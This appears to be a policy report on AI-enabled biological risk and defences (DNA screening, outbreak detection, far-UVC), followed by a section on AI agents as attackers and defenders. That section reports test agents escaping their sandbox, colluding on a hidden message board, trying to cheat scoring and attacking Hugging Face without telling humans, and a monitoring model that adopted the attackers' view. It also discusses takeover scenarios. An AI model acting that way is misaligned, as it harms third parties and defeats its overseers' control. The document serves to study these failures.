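Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

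The researchers later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages recorded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But the AI models were much weaker than those available in late 2026, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for work against biological threats, so their interests were probably opposed.

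AI developers have described a larger effect. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that measurements by his company, Anthropic, in mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought newer models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science degree in another subject through the whole process. The range that Hong and colleagues found includes a doubling but not quite a tripling, so the two results are closer than they appear from the headline figures of 5.2% and 6.6%.

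Anthropic uses a classifier to detect and block answers about biological weapons. In some models it accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei points out that some companies have no such filter and no law requires one, so a company can save money by removing it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that safeguards inside models are harder to enforce in China, where more developers release their models openly.

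### Esvelt's plan

Esvelt wrote his plan for a world in which thousands of people could start a pandemic. He proposes to delay the spread of that capability, detect outbreaks early, and protect people from infection. Delay comes first because the defences will take years to build and threats of punishment cannot deter everyone in the meantime. The table gives his estimates of who might be interested in pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

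| Group | Number | Motive | Can threats deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful states | Under 15 | Knowledge | Yes |
| Rogue states | Under 10 | Deterring others | Yes |
| Extremists | Over 1,000 | Coercion | Somewhat |
| Zealots | Over 1,000 | Mass death | No |

The last two numbers are guesses from historical cases. Esvelt thinks most zealots could not do original research, but a few might have or learn the skills to follow someone else's work. An attacker could fake the evidence of who made a pathogen, so Esvelt would rather states invest in forensic methods for identifying the maker than promise to retaliate.

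To delay the spread of the ability to cause pandemics, Esvelt proposes a treaty against experiments that test whether a virus could cause one. He would also require laboratories to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, so that those who create the risk bear its cost. Scientists look for dangerous viruses to help the world prepare for them, so a ban would sacrifice some useful knowledge. Esvelt argues that a ban would hardly slow medical progress, and that publishing the discovery of a virus that could cause a pandemic would help attackers immediately, long before it led to a vaccine for everyone.

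### Screening DNA orders

His third way of gaining time is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. To screen an order, a company compares it with databases of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse it.

Esvelt estimates that universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Suppose AI put the means of attack within reach of ten million people, and one in a million of them would use it. There would be about ten attackers, and at least one attack would be almost certain. A hundredfold reduction in access would lower the expected number of attackers to 0.1, and the chance of there being any to about 10%. Limiting access therefore matters a great deal where a single successful attack could be ruinous.

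AI has already created a problem for screening, and researchers found it before anyone is known to have exploited it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI design software could change the sequences of hazardous proteins enough for screening software to miss them. They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and found that the screening tools could not detect them reliably. They then worked privately with the companies concerned to improve the screening tools. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

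The variants existed only as computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked, so the remaining 3% doesn't measure how often real attacks would get through. Screening also checks the customer, so a suspicious order can expose the person behind it even if other orders get through. But the databases can list only hazards that somebody has recognised. One scientist, in a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, said a major challenge would be predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist.

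The process resembled the private disclosure of a software flaw, and it was slow. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that two of the researchers had described the problem in a technical report dated October 2023. The finished study appeared in October 2025. The two-year delay was tolerable because no attacker is known to have used the gap.

Changing the law has taken much longer. The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025, and in May gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the rules. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether the office had done so.

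The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough funding.

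The policy does not cover research without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap using existing legislative text. One candidate is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would make screening compulsory for every company that sells to American customers and would test companies' defences with simulated attacks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening.

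About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, ChinaTalk reports, so an American screening law alone would leave many suppliers uncovered. It could still influence foreign companies that want American customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks this commercial pressure may spread screening more effectively than diplomacy.

Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), are ambitious but stop short of complete coverage. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate researchers to buy. Meeting these goals would stop many attempts and make others riskier for the attacker, but some would still succeed, so countries also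 need defences that work after a release.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients with unusual symptoms reach a hospital. By then, an infection that spreads before it causes symptoms may have travelled far. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised it.

Esvelt proposes that laboratories sequence all the genetic material in wastewater samples and use software to search for fragments that become exponentially more common. Any pathogen capable of causing a pandemic has to spread exponentially, so the method needs no list of known threats. Tests for a particular pathogen are more sensitive, and would become useful for mapping its spread once the broader search had found it.

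In 2022 Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. A basic network at major airports worldwide could cost as little as tens of millions. It could sample wastewater or air filters from arriving aircraft, or take swabs from flight crews. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began collecting voluntary nasal swabs from arriving international passengers in 2021. Swabs can reveal an infection that is still too rare to show up in a city's sewage, but only if carriers agree to be swabbed. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, has since turned its monitoring project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, into SecureBio Detection.

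The value of better monitoring depends on how fast the infection grows. Suppose a system detects a pathogen when one person in 1,000 has it, and ten times as much sequencing would detect it at one in 10,000. The extra sequencing brings the warning forward by about 17 days if infections double every five days, and by about 33 days if they double every ten. The extra days are useful, but they prevent infections only if somebody acts on the warning, and each further tenfold increase in sequencing adds only the same number of days again.

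### What can happen in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Meeting that goal would deliver vaccines much sooner than in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

Even so, an infection can grow enormously in 100 days. The table starts from 100 infections and assumes that nothing slows the growth.

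| Infections double every | Doublings in 100 days | Growth | Infections on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | About 1,050,000-fold | About 105 million |
| 10 days | 10 | 1,024-fold | About 102,000 |
| 20 days | 5 | 32-fold | 3,200 |
| 50 days | 2 | 4-fold | 400 |

The table shows why a response lag that would be tolerable for most threats can be disastrous for this one, even though a real outbreak would slow down as people avoided one another or became immune. If infections doubled every five days, starting work on a vaccine 30 days sooner would mean 64 times fewer infections when the vaccine arrived, or eight times fewer if they doubled every ten days.

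Esvelt gives the omicron variant of COVID-19 as an example. South African scientists sequenced it in November 2021, and within 100 days it had infected a quarter of the population of the United States and as much as half of Europe's. Omicron spread unusually fast, so it represents a bad case. But an attacker could release a pathogen in several airports at once, so that it starts spreading from many places instead of one.

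Even if vaccines are available on day 100, as the target requires, a country that vaccinated 1% of its people each day would need another 70 days to reach 70% of them. Better AI might not shorten the total time by much. Esvelt notes that scientists can already design a vaccine of the newest type within 24 hours of sequencing a virus, and that testing, approval, manufacture and distribution take up nearly all the time. Software has the same problem when a patch exists but users haven't installed it.

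Late vaccines can still save many people. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) says that countermeasures within 100 days might have saved millions of lives from COVID-19, but that this target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines have received the most money, while few treatments have progressed beyond the early stages, and some companies dropped theirs as outbreaks subsided. The United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut their funding for international health and research in 2025. The programmes closed in the United States included Project NextGen, which developed improved COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs.

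There was also some progress. A new coalition to develop treatments was due to begin work in 2026, and nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet an advanced World Health Organization standard. Countries adopted a global pandemic agreement in May 2025, but were still negotiating the part on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits when the report appeared in January 2026. The Secretariat, which tracks this work, is due to close in March 2027.

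The cuts show that these defences are hard to fund. A drug for a disease that may never appear has no customers, so a company that develops one usually needs public money. Governments are most willing to provide it just after a pandemic and lose interest as the memory fades. Vaccines and treatments make a pandemic much harder to cause once everyone has them, but a new pathogen could do most of its harm before then.

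### Masks, air and light

Some defences work before anyone has identified the pathogen, because they remove or destroy whatever is in the air. They can also be installed before an attack, so their response lag can be close to zero.

Esvelt would first protect the workers who keep society running. He counts about 10% of the US population in this group, including workers in food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing. He wants each of them to have a powered respirator, which uses a battery-driven pump to push filtered air into a mask. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient could be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious doses, and that a well-filtered respirator in perfect condition would reduce that to between one and six.

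In 2022 he thought no existing respirator was both comfortable enough to wear all day and effective even when worn badly. If a suitable one cost $300, equipping 34 million Americans would cost about $10 billion, or less than 1% of the budget office's estimate for a national missile shield. The $300 price is an assumption, but it would have to be far higher to make respirators expensive by the standards of national defence.

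Ordinary masks are much cheaper, and the main difficulty is getting people to wear them. A large randomised trial in Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic used free masks and repeated encouragement to raise proper mask-wearing from 13% of people to 42%. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Most people still did not wear masks properly, so universal use of better masks could achieve far more. Low uptake can therefore remove much of the protection that an available countermeasure offers a country.

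Ventilation and light need less cooperation. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and Esvelt reports that passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 on aircraft than in other indoor spaces. Matching that rate in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres. It kills microbes but, unlike other germicidal ultraviolet light, hardly penetrates the outer layer of the skin and eyes. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre inactivates about 90% of the pathogens in air or on surfaces. How quickly lamps can deliver that dose depends on how much light people may safely receive, and in 2022 two expert bodies recommended very different limits. The table compares these limits, assuming that people spend eight hours a day under the lamps and the air receives the same dose as they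 do.

| Method | Time to remove or inactivate 90% of airborne pathogens |
|---|---|
| Ventilation at 20 air changes an hour | About 7 minutes |
| Far-UVC at the stricter limit, 23 millijoules a day | 21 to 42 minutes |
| Far-UVC at the looser limit for skin, 478 millijoules a day | 1 to 2 minutes |

Far-UVC cleans the air several times faster than an aircraft's ventilation at the looser exposure limit, but several times slower at the stricter one. Research on long-term safety could therefore improve this defence as much as a better lamp would. The few studies that Esvelt cites found no harm at doses well above the looser limit, but he wanted independent laboratories to repeat them. Lamps can also produce ozone, which buildings would have to keep at safe levels.

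The evidence that far-UVC light kills microbes was strong in 2022, but nobody had measured how much it reduces transmission between people. Esvelt proposed that an organisation with many sites install lamps at all of them, switch on half at random, and compare infections over a year. He doubted that lamps alone would contain something as contagious as measles, because two people talking face to face can infect each other before the light has cleaned the air between them.

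Lamps were also expensive. At 2022 prices, lighting 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people work in that space. Esvelt puts American losses from common infectious diseases at about $2,000 per worker per year, so the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of those losses to pay for themselves. At a tenth of the price, they would need to prevent only 5% to 10%, and many employers might buy them without thinking about pandemics.

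Protecting everyone from the worst imaginable pathogen would cost far more. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, considered what it would take for a whole society to live under the conditions of a maximum-security laboratory. He guessed that some rich countries could manage it with years of warning, but only by devoting most of their economic output to it, as in the Second World War. He did not expect any country to do so for a threat that might never appear.

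### The point at which an outbreak stops growing

Defences can prevent a pandemic without blocking every infection. If each case infects three others on average, cutting transmission by more than two-thirds brings that average below one, and the outbreak dies out.

Several imperfect measures can achieve this together. Suppose masks cut transmission by 40%, while ventilation and far-UVC each cut what remains by 30%. The table uses a standard simple model that assumes nobody is immune at the start, people mix evenly, and the measures stay in place throughout.

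| Measures | People each case infects at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94% of the population infected |
| Masks | 1.8 | 73% infected |
| Masks and ventilation | 1.26 | 38% infected |
| Masks, ventilation and far-UVC | 0.88 | About 8 cases for each case introduced |

(The first three rows assume that the outbreak does not die out by chance in its first days.)

The third measure is no stronger than the second, but it reduces an epidemic to a small cluster of cases because it brings transmission below the epidemic threshold. Above this threshold, a single release can infect much of a country, so protection depends on stopping every attacker. A hundred releases of one case each would cause about 850 infections if transmission stayed below it. That would be terrible if the disease were often fatal, but harm would grow only in proportion to the number of attacks, as it does with fraud,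 and a society could absorb it.

Reducing transmission still helps when it falls short of the threshold, because it gives other defences more time. If each case infects three others and infections double every five days, cutting the number each case infects to 1.26 would lengthen the doubling time to about 24 days. Infections would then grow about 18-fold in 100 days instead of a millionfold, and a vaccine that arrived on day 100 could still protect most people.

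The main weakness of measures that reduce transmission is that they don't cover every place where people infect each other. If half of all transmission happens in homes, measures that stop 90% of it everywhere else reduce the total by only 45%. If each case would otherwise infect three people, it would still infect 1.65, and the outbreak would keep growing. More contagious diseases require larger reductions. If each case infects 12 people, as can happen with measles where nobody is immune, transmission has to fall by about 92% to stop the outbreak from growing.

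### Does attack have the advantage?

Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage with engineered pathogens, because pathogens spread by themselves while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. Unless defenders respond almost at once, much of the damage happens before they can act. He supports better masks, far-UVC and faster vaccines, and thinks future technology might shift the balance towards defence. Until then, he would rely mainly on preventing people from getting the means to attack.

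This argument is convincing for defences that start after the release, and the growth figures support it. It is weaker for lamps and ventilation, which work from the first day. Esvelt believes that early warning and protective equipment together could make countries nearly immune to such attacks, for a small fraction of what they spend on defence. The two agree that few of these protections are in place and that access should be restricted in the meantime, but they differ in how much they expect from defence later. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a similar hope is common among people who work on biosecurity, and OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme explicitly aims at "defensive acceleration".

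Others think the whole threat is overstated, partly because biological attacks have not visibly increased even though the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold and many other tools of biology have improved. But reading DNA is much easier than making a working pathogen, so the cost of sequencing may never have been what stopped attackers. The historical record is also too short to be strong evidence, as with nuclear war. At a risk of 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no engineered pandemic in 25 years.

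Another reason is that practical skill is hard to acquire. In the novice trial, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a laboratory provided. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had a biological weapons programme. A trained virologist led it for years, but it never produced a successful attack. Esvelt cites the same man as evidence that people with scientific training do sometimes want to commit mass murder.

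The objection Amodei takes most seriously is about motive. He argues that people capable of making a dangerous pathogen usually have careers and much to lose, while those who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline. A pathogen might also infect the attacker and would be hard to aim, and making one would take months of patient work. He thinks attacks probably would not begin as soon as they became widely possible.

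But AI could break this link between skill and restraint. Esvelt put the number of suitably trained scientists at about 30,000. If one in a million people would carry out such an attack, there is a 3% chance that those 30,000 include at least one. Among ten million people with AI assistance, the expected number is ten. Stability therefore depends on how much AI helps people without training. The 2025 trial was inconclusive on this, and later models may have changed it.

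Natural pandemics weaken the case for delaying defences until this question is settled. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that DNA screening is only one of many tools, and called for more spending on vaccines and on hospitals' readiness for any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Cleaner air and cheaper germicidal lamps would also reduce ordinary illness, which Esvelt estimates cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017. Preventing a tenth of that would save about $30 billion a year, even if nobody released an engineered pathogen.

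## AI agents as attackers and defenders

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People can use agents to attack, and agents can also attack without anyone intending it. A common answer to both dangers is that well-behaved agents will outnumber harmful ones and be able to contain them.

### The case for containment

The strongest version of the argument is that defenders have three advantages. They have more computing power, because companies and governments own most of the world's data centres, while a harmful agent has to steal computing power or find money to rent it. They have lawful access to the systems they protect, so they can repair or disconnect a bank's network, for example, while an intruder first has to get in. They can also monitor their own systems constantly, so an intruder has to avoid notice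 at every step.

The first AI attackers may be weak, because a hostile system that expects its developer to replace it within months has a reason to act early, even if it will probably fail. These early attacks would give defenders a warning and some practice before they faced anything stronger.

Defenders' advantage in computing power is smaller than their share of it suggests. Suppose harmful agents control 1% of the computing power available for AI and well-behaved systems control the other 99%. The owners of the 99% bought most of it to serve customers, and if they use only 1% of it for security, the two sides are about equal. Even if they used all of it for security, splitting it evenly among 1,000 targets would give each target only about a tenth of what the attackers could direct at one of them. Defenders avoid this problem if they can quickly move their effort to the target under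 attack, or copy what works at one target to all the others.

### Defenders who have to ask first

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AI systems would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) His argument concerns both weapons that favour attackers, such as engineered pathogens, and the conditions under which a well-behaved system works.

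A defensive AI agent that obeys the law, avoids risky actions and needs people's consent can be slow to stop an attack. If it discovers a hostile agent running on rented machines in another country, it can tell its owner, who can ask the hosting company or a foreign court to act. In the meantime, the hostile agent can copy itself elsewhere without asking anyone. Emergency powers could shorten the delay, but governments would have to grant them before the emergency, to systems whose behaviour nobody can fully verify.

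Byrnes argues that people who cannot reliably tell a good AGI from a bad one have reason to restrict both, but the restrictions hold back only the AGI that obeys them. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remedies that might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, running a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct or switch off.

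The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the limits on defenders are fixed. Banks already let software block a suspicious payment without asking a judge, because a wrongly blocked payment is easy to release. Defenders could get similar authority to take other actions that are easy to reverse. That authority would be much harder to justify for an irreversible action, such as destroying someone else's data centre.

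### When one system is far ahead

Another objection is that defenders, even if they are numerous and free to act, might not be able to contain a far more capable opponent. They would have to survive its first attack, find it, and monitor everywhere it might operate. A superintelligent system might invent a weapon that no defender had foreseen. It might also move some of its machinery out of reach, underground or into space, and build up its strength there.

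How likely this is depends on how far one system can get ahead of the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described three possibilities in an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. If every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, where whoever makes the first big discovery uses it to make the next ones before anyone else can.

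A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another. If both double in capability every year, the leader is always 10% ahead. Now suppose that a more capable AI is also better at improving itself, so that capability *x* grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

The lead then develops as follows.

| Capability of the AI that is behind | Capability of the leader at the same time | Ratio |
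|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 110 | 11 |

The two systems look nearly equal for most of this period, so defenders could have little warning before their position collapsed. No real system is known to follow this equation, and limits on chips or electricity would slow growth well before the ratio became extreme. The defenders could also be the ones in the lead, and faster growth would then help them.

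In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In a reply that Kokotajlo (2025) republished in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly change. He argues that a world with AI able to cure most diseases would also have better ways to clean the air, detect infections and treat them. He expects defenders to have the final advantage in computer security, and he thinks people could use their own AI assistants to resist manipulation by a hostile AI.

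This is a good objection to any forecast in which only the attacker improves. But it holds only if people build the defences before the attack and the AI systems running those defences are on their side, and neither is true in the scenario. In its worst ending, the leading American and Chinese systems secretly cooperate against the people who depend on them, so having many strong defenders does not protect them.

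### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was using AI to defend itself. No person had told the agents to attack. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

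METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

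Most of those agents were trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass impossible tasks by cheating. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way, but OpenAI had not installed any such check. The agents could already produce the answers and could have submitted them without attacking anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
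| May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages, and an OpenAI team sees some of this. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service. It takes the service offline and replaces it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
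| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins. |
| 12 July | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop running. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
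| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

The attack on Hugging Face did limited harm. The agents downloaded some private code and reached internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to the test, according to a statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things". The small loss is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would have protected the company from agents that had the same access and were trying to cause damage.

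### Who noticed, and what stopped it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and several signals the models picked out together revealed the intrusion. The attack began on a Saturday. In its post on the following Thursday, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it probably did not respond until after the weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

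By then most of the attack had ended for a reason unrelated to Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents. Its defence worked against them, but nobody knows whether it would have worked against the full group.

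OpenAI was the last party to notice its agents' part in the attack, although it was the best placed to stop them. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's own account includes missed signs and a decision to carry on. After the alarm on 27 June, responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using an improvised message board. They had the information and the means to stop the test more than three weeks before OpenAI did. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand the message board's significance.

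The alarm of 19 July was about agents breaking further into OpenAI's internal systems after Hugging Face had shut them out. While investigating, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which recognised two of them from its own investigation. The link therefore depended on the two companies comparing evidence, and on the agents having made little effort to hide from people. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks but rarely about deceiving humans. An attacker that wanted to stay anonymous might have left much less evidence to compare, which would also have made it harder to punish.

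The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew the source of the attack, and that its chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped, and whose author was convicted. He also thinks a Chinese model doing the same would have caused an international crisis. A developer that expects no penalty for such an escape has less reason to pay for containment, while the company its agents attack pays for the response.

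### What AI did for the defence

After detecting the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. METR's investigators also needed AI to deal with the amount of material. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at a rate of one every ten seconds would take a person about five 40-hour weeks, and most would make little sense without their context.

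Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safety filters blocked the request because it contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, which also kept the stolen credentials on the company's own machines. The episode is a small example of the problem Byrnes describes, because a restriction meant for attackers blocked a defender while the attacking agents ran with their filters off.

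Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance. But a company under attack for the first time may not have approval, and an attacker may try to get it by posing as a defender. Hugging Face advises organisations to test a capable model on their own machines before an emergency, though small organisations are the least likely to do this.

The choice of GLM-5.2 also shows that a defender does not need the strongest model for every job. A defender reading its own records has an easier task than an attacker breaking into a network, and those records are complete. Blocking an attack in progress is harder, because the defending system has to interpret incomplete evidence and act before the attacker's next move.

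### Defenders with the attackers' faults

The containment argument depends on some agents behaving well when others do not, and stopping them or raising the alarm. Almost none did so on the message board, where over 90% of the 533 agents active as the attack developed joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email improper manipulation, but this did not stop the wider attack.

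METR searched about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and found no agent that had tried to alert a human, and only three to six that had considered it. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about two in a million, so their failures were clearly not independent.

One reason is that about 95% of the attackers were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. They also had similar tasks, read the same messages and saw their peers joining in, and some saw no way to report what they had found. The breach is therefore good evidence about adding more copies of the same AI system, but poor evidence about a world with many different ones. If copies used for defence all make the same mistake, a thousand of them may provide little more protection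 than one.

Giving agents a clear way to report to people would remove one of these causes with little effort. It would not help much if the agents considered the message board a sufficient authority, as some did.

The same problem affected METR's investigation, which relied for much of its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model's analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a routine test, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no instance of the model lying but could not rule it out.

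Monitoring an AI agent with a different developer's model should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Developers train their models on much of the same text and reward them in similar ways, so the models may share faults. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases of agents from major developers doing what their users did not want, escaping from tests or faking results.

Different kinds of controls are less likely to fail together. Suppose three controls each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all rely on the same model and miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI similarly calls for overlapping controls that do not depend on one another, such as network restrictions and separate monitoring of what agents do.

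A person can be one of these controls. In a case the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, a human maintainer rejected malicious code. Human review is useful because a person is unlikely to share a model's particular faults. But it works only if people have time for it, and many maintainers of open-source software are already struggling with flaw reports from AI.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the standard instructions and software used when it sells its models reduced its agents' tendency to break into systems outside the test by more than a factor of 100. Nobody outside OpenAI, whose models caused the breach, has confirmed this. Even a real hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents share discoveries. It would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and if one found a way in, it could tell the others.

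### How long a lead lasts

Defenders do best when they have better AI than attackers, but that advantage lasts only until attackers get models of the same quality. Open-weight models limit how long it lasts, because developers cannot withdraw them after release and users can remove their safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In November 2024, using different measures, it had estimated a lag of five to 22 months. Both estimates are of general ability, so the lag in hacking could be shorter or longer, and the October 2025 estimate is now a year old. Hugging Face's experience suggests that by mid-2026 open-weight models were at least useful for serious security work. When the company published its disclosure, it could not tell whether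 its attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one.

Defenders get a longer head start if a developer lets them use a model before its public release. Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners about two months. If attackers get an equally good open model three months after the release, defenders have roughly 150 days in total. PHP's developers took 81 days to patch the PHP2Shell flaws, and the median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to install patches completely. At those speeds, a typical organisation would finish in 124 days, about a month before attackers had the open model, but without early access it would finish about a month after. Volunteers with years of unrepaired flaws would finish too late in both cases.

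The head start also depends on attackers having to wait for an open-weight model. A criminal may trick a commercial model into helping, and a state may steal one. In July the attacking agents were running inside OpenAI, which gave them access to a model that no outside defender could use. Getting a model before the public therefore gives defenders no protection from a developer's own systems. Defences against those systems have to be in place before the developer trains or tests the model.

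### Authority to act at machine speed

Agents can do a great deal of damage while people are deciding how to respond. The attack on Hugging Face spread to much of the company's infrastructure within about a day of its first success, over a weekend. A defence that waits until Monday for people to decide is too slow, which is the main reason to let defensive AI systems act without human approval.

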